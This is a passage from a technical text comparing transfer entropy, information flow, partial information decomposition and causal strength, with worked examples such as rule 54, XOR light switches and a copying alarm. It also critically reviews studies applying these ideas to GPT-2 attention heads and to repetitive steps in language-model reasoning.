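| 50% of steps | 90% of steps | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 99% | 0.11 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Always | Always | 0 | 1 bit |

In the top row, the source is a series of fair coin flips, as in the earlier noisy copying example, and the two measures give the same value. In the second row, the link is just as strong, but the source changes less often. The target's last state then predicts well what it will receive from the source next, so observing the source adds less. In the bottom row, the target always repeats itself, so the source adds nothing to the prediction even though it alone determines the target. A low transfer entropy from a slowly changing source is therefore weak evidence against an influence.

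### Background and gliders in rule 54

Lizier and Prokopenko compared the measures in a system with many interacting parts, the cellular automaton rule 54, which they ran with 10,000 cells for 600 steps. Under this rule, a cell flips its state if at least one of its two neighbours holds a 1, and otherwise keeps it. Most of the pattern is a background that repeats in space and time, with gliders travelling across it and colliding. The averages for the influence of a cell's left neighbour on its next state were as follows.

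| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Apparent transfer entropy, k = 16 | 0.080 bits |
| Complete transfer entropy, k = 16 | 0.193 bits |
| Complete transfer entropy, k = 1 | 0.521 bits |
| Information flow, imposing the cell and its right neighbour | 0.523 bits |

The value of the flow follows from the rule. The left neighbour affects whether the cell flips only when the right neighbour holds a 0, because a 1 on the right flips the cell anyway. Suppose 47.6% of cells hold a 1. The left neighbour then matters in 52.4% of cases, and its entropy is 0.998 bits, so the flow is 0.524 × 0.998 = 0.523 bits. The same percentage accounts for the highest flow that Lizier and Prokopenko found for any single configuration, which was log₂(1/0.476) = 1.07 bits.

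In the background, the transfer entropy with k = 16 almost vanishes, because each cell repeats a short sequence and its last 16 states are enough to predict the next one. The flow there is about as high as anywhere else, since changing a neighbour's state would often change the cell's next state. The longest sequences repeat every four steps, which a two-state cell could not do alone, so the cells need their neighbours to keep the pattern going. Each cell stores some information in its neighbours and gets it back a few steps later. Ay and Polani's copying system works in the same way on a smaller scale.

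At the gliders, the transfer entropy is high in the direction of travel. The local complete transfer entropy reached 9.22 bits, meaning that the cell's past and its other neighbour had given the next state a probability of only about 1 in 600. A glider interrupts the background pattern, and the cell's own past does little to predict it. The flow hardly differs between gliders and background, because the same combinations of neighbouring states occur in both and the rule gives each combination the same next state. Imposing the neighbouring states also blocks any effect of the longer past, and a glider stands out only against that past. The flow therefore describes the links between cells, while the transfer entropy shows when and where a link carries information that the target's history did not already contain.

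Lizier and Prokopenko also measured transfer from a cell two places to the left of the target, which is too far away to affect it within one step. The apparent transfer entropy still highlighted the gliders, with local values of up to 6 bits, because the distant cell's state is correlated with that of the neighbour in between. The information flow was zero. The complete transfer entropy was also zero, because the target cell and its two immediate neighbours already determine its next state.

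### When transfer entropy can stand in for information flow

Lizier and Prokopenko recommend first using information flow, where possible, to find which variables directly affect the target. The analyst can then use transfer entropy from only those sources to describe how the system stores, transfers and combines information. They recommend using both the apparent and complete forms of transfer entropy, with as long a target history as possible. Transfer entropy from any other source may still be useful for forecasting, but they would not call it information transfer.

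When the analyst can't intervene, doesn't know the rules and can't use an adjustment formula, complete transfer entropy may serve as a substitute for the direct flow. The two are equal under three conditions:

1. The target history contains exactly those of the target's past states that directly affect its next state.
2. Every needed combination of values of the source and the other direct causes occurs in the record.
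3. The source has the same distribution whether the other causes take their values naturally or by intervention: p(a|s) = p(a|do(s)).

Under the first condition, transfer entropy conditions on the same variables that the flow imposes. Since these are all the target's other direct causes, observing a combination of values and setting it give the same distribution for the target, so the numerators of the two log ratios match. The third condition makes the denominators match, because both then average over the source's values with the same weights. The second condition ensures that every term in the flow also appears in the transfer entropy.

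In rule 54, a cell's next state depends on only one of its own past states, so the right history length is k = 1. All the combinations occur. The third condition holds approximately, because setting the other two cells wouldn't change the source and the mutual information between the source and those cells is only 0.01 bits. This is why the values of 0.521 and 0.523 bits are so close. This mutual information is 0.03 bits in rule 110 and 0.13 bits in rule 18, so the match should be less exact there.

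Niemiro's slowly changing source shows what happens when the history is too long. The target's own past has no effect on its next state, so the right history length is 0. With no history, transfer entropy equals the delayed mutual information, 1 − h(b), which is also the flow. Adding the target's last state breaks the third condition too, because that state is correlated with the source. In the second row of the table, this lowers transfer entropy from 0.53 to 0.33 bits.

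All three conditions refer to the target's direct causes, which the analyst often hopes to discover from the same data. Lizier and Prokopenko suggested building the set of causes by adding one source at a time, as the greedy search does, but left testing this to later work. Such a search misses unrecorded causes, so calling its result complete transfer entropy assumes that the list of causes is complete.

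### Combinations that never occur

The second condition fails in the alternating series. To calculate the flow from Y to X while imposing X's present state, we need to know what X does next for all four combinations of X's and Y's states. The record contains only two of them, because X and Y always differ. If both were 0, X would next become 0 in the copying system and 1 in the inverting system. The flow could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, depending on the mechanism.

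Transfer entropy can still be computed in such cases, because its formula includes only combinations that occur, so the failure is easy to miss. Lizier and Prokopenko use an example from the philosophy of causation, in which a short circuit starts a fire if there is inflammable material nearby. Fires can also start in other ways, such as when someone overturns a lighted oil stove. If short circuits near inflammable material never occur in the record without another trigger, transfer entropy can't reveal that short circuits cause fires.

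The error can be large. Suppose that half of a city's buildings store inflammable material, and that these buildings all have new wiring that never short-circuits. The others have old wiring, which short-circuits on 20% of days, so the average over all buildings is 10%. No short circuit in the record has started a fire, and the complete transfer entropy from short circuits to fires is 0. To calculate the flow, we set whether a building contains inflammable material. Moving material into a building doesn't change its wiring, so the short-circuit rate remains 10%. Where the material is present, short circuits determine whether there is a fire, which contributes 0.47 bits, the entropy of an event with probability 10%. This case has a weight of one half, so the flow is 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.23 bits. A landlord who looked only at the transfer entropy might see no danger in storing the material in an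 old building.

The flow formula requires the missing combinations, so an analyst who tries to compute it from records at least discovers that they are missing. Lizier and Prokopenko had this problem when they tested the cell two places away as a possible cause. The test meant imposing values on more cells, and rule 54 never produced some of the combinations they needed, so they had to compute the flow from the rule itself.

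### An effect that neither measure detects

The flow can miss some effects of an intervention even when the mechanism is fully known. Niemiro describes two towns, Undover and Andover, with two railway tracks between them. A train leaves Undover on a track chosen at random. A minute later, a train leaves Andover in the opposite direction, on the track that Undover reported as free. The trains never collide, so observing which track Andover chose gives no information about crashes.

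If someone instead sets Andover's track without regard to the report, the probability of a crash is 1/2 whichever track they pick, so the information flow from Andover's track to a crash is 0. Yet the intervention has raised the risk of a crash from 0 to 1/2. The flow formula compares the possible settings with each other, not with the undisturbed system, so it misses an effect of the intervention itself.

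Niemiro argues that causal independence should require the target to behave as it would without the intervention. The obvious repair puts the target's undisturbed distribution in the denominator of the log ratio. But if the trains collided in 1% of undisturbed cases, the repaired measure would be 2.33 bits, although no one can gain more than 1 bit on average about an outcome with two equally likely values. As the undisturbed crash rate approaches zero, the measure grows without limit. Niemiro concludes that information theory and the idea of intervention are difficult to reconcile. For practical purposes, a weaker conclusion is enough. The flow shows whether the choice of setting matters, and anyone planning to intervene should also compare the target's distribution before and after.

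### Attempts at a unified theory

Tian, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation*, derive both measures from a single expression. They start from the fact that each is a conditional mutual information. Transfer entropy uses the probabilities of the undisturbed system, and information flow uses those of the experiment with interventions. Either measure then splits into two terms. With history lengths of 1, the split for transfer entropy is

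T(X→Y) = I(Xₜ ; Yₜ₊₁) + [ I(Xₜ ; Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) − I(Xₜ ; Yₜ₊₁) ]

The first term is the delayed mutual information. The bracket is positive if synergy dominates, meaning that source and target history together provide more information about the next state than the sum of what each provides alone. It is negative if redundancy dominates, meaning that they largely provide the same information.

For the hidden coin flip, the sum is 1 + 0 = 1 bit. For the alternating series, it is 1 − 1 = 0, because X's past already contains everything that Y could add. When we set X's present state in the copying system and vary Y independently of it, the redundancy disappears and the flow is 1 + 0 = 1 bit.

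The split helps explain why transfer entropy is zero in a particular case. It also shows that if the source alone predicts the target's next state better than the target's own past does, the transfer entropy must be positive. But the equation holds for any three variables, since it only adds and subtracts the same term. Prediction and intervention differ only in the choice of distribution, and the analyst still has to find the interventional one. When Tian and colleagues define an effect size for causal relations, they substitute complete transfer entropy for the flow and assume a well-chosen set of other variables, so the conditions set out by Lizier and Prokopenko apply again.

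Smirnov, in *Information transfers and flows in Markov chains as dynamical causal effects*, develops a common framework in a different way. He starts with the simplest causal effects in a Markov chain and builds up more complex ones step by step, which yields 11 measures. These include transfer entropy and information flow as separate measures.

### Which measure to use

| Question | What is available | Measure | What to check |
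|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source help to forecast the target? | Recordings | Transfer entropy with a long target history | Don't read the result as an effect, since a hidden driver can produce it |
| Would setting the source to different values change the target? | Experiments, or the system's rules | Information flow, imposing only the target's other direct causes | The source must still vary, and the undisturbed system needs a separate comparison |
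| The same | Recordings and a known causal network | Information flow from an adjustment formula | Every combination that the formula needs must occur |
| The same | Recordings and a list of direct causes, but no usable adjustment formula | Complete transfer entropy with only the directly relevant past states | The source should be nearly independent of the other causes |
| The same | Recordings that lack needed combinations or a common cause | Neither measure settles it | Run an experiment, or report the range of possible flows |
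| When and where does a known cause bring new information? | Recordings | Local transfer entropy, apparent and complete, with a long target history | A low value may only mean that the target is predictable |

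## When inputs matter only in combination

Many staircases have one light and two switches, and the light is on whenever the switches are in different positions, so its state is the XOR of the two positions. Suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. Seeing both switches then tells you whether the light is on, but seeing only one gives you no information about it. Transfer entropy and information flow give a value for each source (here, each switch), and it isn't obvious what that value should be when the effect of each switch depends entirely on the other.

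James, Barnett and Crutchfield argue in *Information Flows?* (2016) that transfer entropy gives the wrong value when inputs matter only in combination. They hold that information has moved from a source to a target only if its cause lies solely in the source's past, and they call such information localized.

### Two examples with XOR

In their first example, X is a series of fair coin flips, and Y's next state is the XOR of the current states of X and Y. A lamp with a push button works in this way. Y is whether the lamp is on, X is whether someone presses the button, and a press turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. The lamp's past doesn't help predict its next state, because that depends on a fresh flip. The button's past doesn't help either, because a press can leave the lamp on or off. Together they determine the next state, so the transfer entropy is

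T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Xₜ) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

A target that copied each flip would give the same value. But James and colleagues point out that the calculation also works in the other order. The button's past alone gives no information about the lamp's next state, and adding the lamp's past then provides the full bit. The reason for attributing this bit to the button therefore applies equally to the lamp's own past. They conclude that the bit comes from both pasts together, and that transfer entropy overestimates how much information moved from the button to the lamp.

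The second example works like the staircase light. X and Y are independent series of coin flips, and the next state of a third series, Z, is their XOR. The transfer entropy from each input to Z is 0, although X and Y together fully control Z. The conditional transfer entropy from each input, given the other, is 1 bit. These add up to 2 bits, but Z has an entropy of only 1 bit. Attributing Z's entropy to one input at a time avoids the double counting, but whichever input comes first gets 0 bits and the other gets 1.

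The critique traces both problems to a misunderstanding of conditional mutual information. I(X;Y|Z) includes any dependence between X and Y that appears only when Z is known, but analysts often take it to be only what X and Y share after the influence of Z is removed. Conditioning could then never raise the value, yet in both examples it raises it from 0 to 1 bit. *Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) quotes Schreiber's original argument for transfer entropy, which was that common influences "are excluded by appropriate conditioning of transition probabilities". Conditioning does exclude them when the analyst has recorded them, but it may also add dependence that appears only when the conditioning variable is known.

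The problem also affects networks in which analysts draw an arrow for each positive transfer entropy. In the second example, such a network would have three unconnected points. With conditional transfer entropy, it would have an arrow from each switch, exactly as if each had a separate effect. In their 2016 critique, James and colleagues suggest using hypergraphs instead, in which one link can join several variables. They accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and object only to interpreting it as information moving from one place to another.

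### Splitting information into four parts

Partial information decomposition separates what conditioning removes from what it adds. For two inputs X and Z and an output Y, it divides the information that the inputs jointly provide about the output into four parts:

- R, the redundant information, which each input carries alone
- U_X, the unique information that only X carries
- U_Z, the unique information that only Z carries
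- S, the synergistic information, which only their combination carries

The parts must add up to the ordinary quantities:

I(X;Y) = R + U_X

I(Z;Y) = R + U_Z

I(X,Z;Y) = R + U_X + U_Z + S

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives the conditional mutual information:

I(X;Y|Z) = U_X + S

Conditioning on Z therefore removes the redundant information and adds the synergistic information. If X is the source's past, Z the target's past and Y the target's next state, the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z is the transfer entropy. Transfer entropy is therefore unique plus synergistic information, while delayed mutual information is unique plus redundant information. The three simplest cases are shown below, in bits.

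| Target's next state | Delayed mutual information | Transfer entropy | Redundant | Unique to the source | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the source's coin flip | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternates in step with the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR of the source's coin flip and its own state | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Transfer entropy minus delayed mutual information, the bracketed term in Tian and colleagues' split, equals S − R. If no part can be negative and delayed mutual information is zero, then R and U_X are both zero and all the transfer entropy is synergistic. This happened in Schreiber's second simulated chain, where the effect of weak coupling depended on whether source and target agreed.

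### Transfer that depends on the target's state

Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, call the unique part of transfer entropy state-independent and the synergistic part state-dependent. Suppose one lamp is toggled by a push button and another is controlled by a switch with marked "on" and "off" positions. If a coin flip decides whether the button is pressed and which position the switch is set to, the transfer entropy is 1 bit in both cases. But a person can turn on the lamp with the marked switch without looking at it, while a person using the push button first has to know whether the lamp is already on.

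Control engineers distinguish open-loop control, where the controller acts without observing the system's state, from closed-loop control, where it observes the state and responds to it. Williams and Beer prove that this distinction matches the one between state-independent and state-dependent transfer. A controller can bring a system to any chosen state with certainty, without observing it, if and only if it can do so using state-independent transfer alone.

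They illustrate a mixture of the two with a target that copies the source's coin flip whenever its own state is 0. When its state is 1, it inverts the flip with probability d and copies it otherwise. With d = 0 the target behaves like the lamp with the marked switch, and with d = 1 like the lamp with the push button. With d = 0.5, the source determines the next state half of the time and is irrelevant the other half, so the transfer entropy is 0.5 bits. Someone who sees only the source can predict the next state correctly 75% of the time, which gives a delayed mutual information of 0.19 bits. The target's current state alone doesn't help predict the next one, so there is no redundancy. The transfer entropy therefore consists of 0.19 bits of state-independent and 0.31 bits of state-dependent transfer.

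In the recording of the sleeping patient, Williams and Beer found that state-independent transfer between heart and breath was consistent with zero in both directions. Delayed mutual information was entirely redundant and transfer entropy was entirely state-dependent, so the two measures had no component in common. Heart rate was most informative about the next breathing state when chest volume was low, somewhat less when it was high, and very little near the average.

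They also applied the two-source decomposition, with the patient's blood oxygen as the second source. Almost none of the transfer to breathing was unique to oxygen, so heart rate could account for almost all of oxygen's apparent influence. However, definitions of redundancy other than the one they used can give different results.

### Why no definition of the parts is generally accepted

The decomposition has four unknown parts but only three independent equations. In the simplest cases, the left side of an equation is zero, so the parts that add up to it must all be zero, because none can be negative. The equations then give the remaining parts. In all other cases, someone has to define one of the parts, and the equations then give the other three.

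Williams and Beer define redundancy. For each value y of the output, they calculate how much information each input gives about that value on average, take the smaller amount, and average over all values of y:

R = Σ_y p(y) min { I(y;X), I(y;Z) }, where I(y;X) = Σₓ p(x|y) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

The definition compares amounts of information without checking whether the inputs give the same information. Suppose the target is a display with two windows. At each step, the left window copies the source's latest coin flip, and its previous flip moves to the right window. The source gives 1 bit about the next display (the left window), and the display's past gives a different bit (the right window). Since both amounts are 1 bit, the definition gives a redundancy of 1 bit, which leaves nothing unique to the source. The whole transfer entropy of 1 bit is then classified as state-dependent, even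 though the left window copies the source whatever the display showed before.

In 2014 Bertschinger and colleagues proposed defining unique information instead, a choice that Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) adopt in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*:

U_X = min over Q of I_Q(X;Y|Z)

Here Q ranges over all joint distributions that match the real system in how X relates to Y and how Z relates to Y, though X and Z may relate to each other differently. For the display, the next state reveals both the source's flip and the earlier one, so only one such distribution exists and the unique information is 1 bit. This definition makes the transfer entirely state-independent, as one would expect. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) found an equally complete disagreement between Williams and Beer's definition and its own.

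The 2018 paper by James and colleagues takes another approach, which comes from cryptography. One person sees the source's past, another sees the target's next state, and they want to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper sees the target's past. The rate at which they can produce the key measures what the source's past and the target's next state share with each other alone. This rate is hard to calculate, so the paper uses an upper limit, the lowest conditional mutual information that can be reached by garbling what the eavesdropper sees. For the push button, completely garbling the lamp's current state lowers this limit to 0, so the whole bit is synergistic.

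The paper applies this to daily price movements of the S&P 500 and 252 of its stocks from 2000 to 2008. Transfer from the source alone was significant from the index to 80 stocks, but from no stock to the index. Synergistic transfer was significant for only five stocks, always from the stock to the index. Because the new measure can produce more false positives than transfer entropy, James and colleagues recommend using transfer entropy to test for a link and the new measure only to quantify it.

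A better formula can't resolve all of the disagreement, because some of the properties researchers want are incompatible. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no definition can satisfy all three of these: no part is negative, relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing, and the decomposition for an output with two components equals the decomposition for the first component plus that for the second given the first.

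*Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) proves that, with three or more inputs, no decomposition can both keep every part non-negative and handle a known input in the way that seems natural, which is to calculate what the other inputs share separately for each of its values and then average. With two inputs, a decomposition can do both. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-input systems whose parts are identical under a broad class of definitions but whose total information differs, so the parts can't always add up to the total. An analyst who reports a decomposition should therefore name the definition and, ideally, check whether another one changes the conclusion.

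### Does information flow have the same fault?

The 2016 critique conjectures that Ay and Polani's measure also fails to distinguish separate from joint influences, but doesn't calculate an example. The staircase light is a simple test. If someone sets switch X to either position and leaves Y alone, the light is on with probability 1/2, so every log ratio is log₂ 1 = 0 and the total flow from X to Z is 0. If someone also sets Y, X's position determines whether the light is on, but the probability averaged over X's positions is still 1/2. Every log ratio is then log₂(1/0.5) = 1, so the flow from X to Z with Y imposed is 1 bit. The table compares these results with those for a light that only switch X controls.

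| | Light copies X | Light is the XOR of X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total flow from X | 1 bit | 0 |
| Flow from X, imposing Y | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Flow from Y, imposing X | 0 | 1 bit |
| Joint flow from X and Y | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The conjecture is right about the second row, where a joint influence and a separate one give the same value. In the XOR column, the two flows with imposing also add up to 2 bits, twice the joint flow. The flows equal the corresponding mutual information and conditional mutual information because the switches are independent and have no common cause with the light, so an analyst would learn the same from intervening as from watching. The push button gives the same result, with a flow from button to lamp of 0 bits without imposing and 1 bit when imposing the lamp's current state.

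In the diamond network, where the two inputs of an XOR always match, imposing one of them revealed an influence that no recording could show. Intervention couldn't assign that influence to one input, because the mechanism needs both. But the total flow and the flow with imposing together distinguish the two lights in the table.

### A joint influence is still an influence

Someone on the stairs could reasonably say that either switch works, because flipping it changes the light whatever the position of the other switch. The total flow from one switch is 0 only because it averages over the other switch's positions, so that flipping turns the light on in half of the cases and off in the other half. The 2016 critique accepts that a positive transfer entropy "certainly implies a kind of influence", but disputes assigning that influence to one source.

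Schamberg and colleagues interpret the total flow as a total effect and the flow with imposing as a controlled direct effect, the effect of the source while the imposed variables stay fixed. For each switch of the staircase light, the total effect is zero but the controlled direct effect is not. Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2024), in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, write that this combination "appears contradictory and difficult to interpret". They propose to credit a source only if it remains informative no matter which other variables, if any, one conditions on. Their measure is the lowest conditional mutual information across these choices. For the light, each switch gets min(0, 1) = 0 and the pair gets 1 bit, so the network has a single link, from the pair to the light.

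This removes the double counting, but the result depends on how people use the switches. Kořenek and colleagues also calculate a case in which the second switch is up 80% of the time. The first switch alone then carries 0.28 bits about the light, so it gets its own link even though the wiring is the same. The measure is useful for describing which variables carry information in normal operation. A person who wants to control the light needs the flow with imposing, which shows that either switch is enough if the person can see the light.

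Joint influences also occur outside systems designed to compute XOR. Kořenek and colleagues cite research finding that a branch of a single human cortical neuron responds strongly when only one of two inputs is active and weakly when both are.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, found joint influences in the language model GPT-2 by intervening on ten of its attention heads, the components that carry information between words. The model completed sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The researchers replaced the activity of some heads with its average and tried all 1,024 combinations of heads to keep or replace. With the other nine replaced, keeping the head labelled 10.0 lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.24 logits (units of the model's raw scores). In the most favourable of the 512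 combinations of the other heads, keeping it raised the preference by 0.78 logits. A test of one head at a time would have missed this contribution, but because 0.78 is a maximum, it is a poor guide to the head's typical effect.

### Redundant and synergistic steps in a model's reasoning

Language models that reason in writing often repeat themselves, and Halder and colleagues used the decomposition in October 2026 to find the repetitive steps. The two inputs are the current step and all the steps before it, and the output is the final answer. A step should count as repetitive if what it reveals about the answer is mostly redundant with what came before. Their index for a step is

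index = R − η × max(U, S)

where U is the unique information in the current step and η is a number of at least 1 that sets how strict the test is. If the index is positive, the step counts as repetitive. The score of a whole reasoning trace is its number of repetitive steps.

One trace is not enough to estimate probabilities, so the method creates variants:

1. A language model rewrites the problem and its solution up to 50 times, changing the numbers but keeping the steps.
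2. A small text encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns the current step, the earlier steps and the answer of each variant into vectors (embeddings).
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts each of the three sets of vectors into ten clusters.
4. The researchers count how often each combination of clusters occurs and calculate the parts, using the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues.

On PRMBench, a collection of reasoning traces with labelled faults, the index correctly classified 61.91% of steps as redundant or not. Cosine similarity between the embeddings scored 51.60%, and a measure of how much each step reduces the model's uncertainty about the next word scored 48.38%. Both are weak baselines, since always choosing the more common label would score at least 50%.

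The researchers then compared the score with the length of reasoning traces from three models on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (AIME2025). A rank correlation of 1 would mean that longer traces always have higher scores.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

These correlations overstate how well the score tracks individual traces. Halder and colleagues sorted the traces by length into 50 groups for GSM8K and 7 for AIME2025, then correlated the group averages, which removes most of the scatter. The score is also a count of steps, so a trace with more steps has more chances to score highly.

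In a further experiment, they fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on nine sets of solutions to the same 1,000 problems. The sets' average scores ranged from 1.71 to 3.50 repetitive steps. Models trained on less repetitive solutions wrote shorter reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.98 between score and length), and their accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 89.5%. Choosing solutions with low scores therefore looks like a practical way to shorten reasoning. But low-scoring solutions also tend to be short, so the experiment doesn't show that removing repetition works better than choosing the shorter solution.

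The estimates of the parts are much less certain. Ten clusters for each of three variables give 1,000 possible combinations, and 50 variants can fill only a small share of them. In a sample of 50, two unrelated variables spread evenly over ten clusters would appear to share about 1.2 bits. The variants also aren't independent, because the language model produces each one by rewriting the previous one.

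The number of clusters matters even with more data. For one word problem, Halder and colleagues used 1,000 variants and repeated the calculation with 15 and 20 clusters. They report that the overall pattern stayed the same. Redundancy was always the largest part at the fifth step, where the model rechecks its answer, but the index changes sign with the number of clusters at η = 1.25, the value they used for this problem.

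| Clusters | Redundant | Unique to the fifth step | Synergistic | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.628 | 0.382 | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| 15 | 0.710 | 0.462 | 0.223 | 0.133 |
| 20 | 0.699 | 0.565 | 0.242 | −0.008 |

In the same problem, someone runs x miles a day, five days a week, at 10 miles an hour, and the answer is the number of hours they run each week, x/2. Only x varies, and the first step already includes it, so the fourth step, which calculates the answer, can't add any unique or synergistic information. Yet with ten clusters its estimated unique information is 0.71, about twice the redundancy of 0.36. An exact calculation would classify every later step that contains a number depending on x as repetitive, including the steps that do the arithmetic. The estimate avoids this only because the clusters lose most of the detail in the numbers, so it measures how visible the answer is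 in the clustered embeddings rather than how much information the text contains.

Halder and colleagues acknowledge that encoding and clustering can lose information, and that the results may depend on the choice of encoder and clustering method. Their error tests also don't show whether the model relied on a given step. When they corrupted the numbers in individual steps, the unique information of those steps fell, but they kept the final answer fixed instead of letting the model continue from the corrupted step.

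## When inputs depend on each other or act along several paths

The two switches of the staircase light are independent, so watching them and setting them give the same results. In many systems the inputs depend on each other, and then the measures can give different values even for a single XOR.

Suppose a device stores a bit Z, which is a fair coin flip, and a copy of it, X, which is wrong 10% of the time. An alarm Y goes on when the two differ, so Y is the XOR of X and Z and is on 10% of the time. Depending on the measure, the influence of X on Y is 0, 0.47 or 1 bit.

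### Three answers for one device

Someone who knows only Z expects the alarm to be on with a probability of 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Knowing X as well removes all of it, so the conditional mutual information is

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z) = 0.47 − 0 = 0.47 bits

To find the total flow from X to Y, we set X and leave Z alone. Z is still a fair coin flip, so the alarm is on half the time whether we set X to 0 or 1. The total flow is therefore 0.

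If we also impose Z, the two settings determine the alarm. The flow then depends on how X varies after someone sets Z, which is the factor p(x|do(z)). X is a copy of Z, so if we set Z to 0, X is 0 with a probability of 90%. Averaged over X, the alarm is off 90% of the time, and the flow is

0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47 bits

Now suppose that X is the original and Z the copy. The records look the same, and the total flow is still 0, because the alarm is on 10% of the time whatever value we give X. But setting Z no longer affects X, which stays a fair coin flip. The average probability of an alarm is then 1/2, and the flow from X to Y imposing Z is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

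Causal strength, a measure Janzing and colleagues proposed in 2013, is 1 bit in both versions. It measures the effect of cutting the wire from X to the alarm and feeding the open end a random bit. The alarm is then on half of the time, whatever the values of X and Z. Before the cut, X and Z together determined the alarm, so the log ratio is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 for every combination of their values.

The differences grow as the copy gets better.

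| Copying errors | Conditional mutual information | Total flow from X | Flow imposing Z, if Z causes X | Flow imposing Z, if X causes Z | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the alarm never turns on. Janzing and colleagues argue that the link from X still matters, because without it the alarm couldn't stay off for both values of Z.

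### Five postulates for the strength of an arrow

Janzing and colleagues started from five properties that they expect of a measure of causal strength:

1. If a set of arrows has zero strength, the network without those arrows still fits the data, meaning that each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its remaining parents are known.
2. If the whole network is X → Y, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information I(X;Y).
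3. The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its parents and on the joint distribution of those parents (locality).
4. The strength of X → Y is at least the conditional mutual information between X and Y, given Y's other parents.
5. If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it (heredity).

The second postulate is plausible because only the arrow can have produced the dependence between X and Y. Janzing and colleagues considered channel capacity as an alternative, which is the highest mutual information that any distribution of X could produce. But capacity measures potential influence and can depend on values of X that rarely occur. Locality means the strength of X → Y should not depend on where X got its value. The fourth postulate holds that an arrow must be at least as strong as the dependence that it alone creates.

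Transfer entropy conflicts with the second and third postulates taken together. If we rewire the device so that the alarm repeats X and ignores Z, Z is no longer a parent of Y. Locality then lets us disregard Z, and the second postulate gives the arrow from X to Y a strength of 1 bit. But the conditional mutual information given Z is only 0.47 bits, and it would be 0 if X copied Z perfectly. Transfer entropy is the same calculation whenever Z is an earlier state of the target that the source has copied, as in the system where two series copy each other.

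Janzing and colleagues admit that this system is a "somewhat unfair" test, because no amount of data could distinguish it from two series that never interact. They added random errors to the copying to make the two cases distinguishable. With a 1% error rate in each direction, the transfer entropy is 0.06 bits and the causal strength is 0.92 bits, so transfer entropy misses most of the influence even when that influence can be detected from the data.

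Information flow violates different postulates depending on what the analyst imposes. A total flow of 0 would allow us to delete the arrow from X to the alarm, but X and Y share 0.47 bits given Z, so the smaller network doesn't fit the data. This violates the first and fourth postulates. Imposing Z solves that problem, but the flow then violates locality. In both versions of the device, the alarm works the same way and X and Z have the same joint distribution, yet the flow is 0.47 bits in one and 1 bit in the other.

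### Cutting an arrow

To calculate causal strength, one replaces the target's rule with its average over independent values of the source:

p_cut(y|z) = Σ_x′ p(y|x′,z) p(x′)

The strength is the relative entropy between the joint distributions before and after the cut, and only the target's rule differs between them:

C(X→Y) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [ p(y|x,z) / p_cut(y|z) ]

Z stands for all the other parents of Y. The open end of the cut wire receives values drawn from p(x′) rather than p(x′|z), because someone at the cut could observe X but not Z.

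Janzing and colleagues consider a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also more likely to request it. X is whether a person decides to get vaccinated, Z is age and Y is infection. Cutting the arrow from X to Y means distributing the same number of doses at random, regardless of age and intention. Causal strength measures how much each person's risk of infection under this scheme differs from the risk when people act on their own decisions.

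Using p(x′|z) in the formula instead would give p(y|z) in the denominator, and the result would be the conditional mutual information. This corresponds to ignoring the arrow rather than cutting it. A theorem in the 2013 paper relates the two:

C(X→Y) = I(X;Y|Z) + D( p(y|z) ‖ p_cut(y|z) )

For the alarm, the first term is 0.47 bits. The second term compares an alarm that is on 10% of the time with one that is on half the time, and is 0.53 bits. Causal strength is their sum, 1 bit. When X and Z are independent, the second term is 0, so causal strength equals conditional mutual information. The first term is 0 when X is a fixed function of Z, and causal strength then equals the second term.

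With samples instead of known probabilities, the analyst can simulate the cut by shuffling:

1. Fit an equation for the target, y = f(x, z, e), where e is random noise, and work out the value of e for each observation.
2. Split the observations into two halves and leave the first half as it is.
3. In the second half, shuffle the values of X among the rows, and recalculate Y from the shuffled X and the row's own Z and e.
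4. Put the original values of X back, but keep the new values of Y.
5. Estimate the relative entropy between the first half and the altered second half.

With 2,000 observations of the alarm, each half has 1,000 rows. About 100 rows in each half show an alarm before the shuffle, and about 500 in the second half do afterward. Each combination of X, Y and Z that occurs in the first half is about half as frequent in the second, so the estimate is close to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Analysts also shuffle the source to make surrogate data for transfer entropy, but there they keep the target's recorded values. Here they recalculate those values, which requires knowing or learning how the target works.

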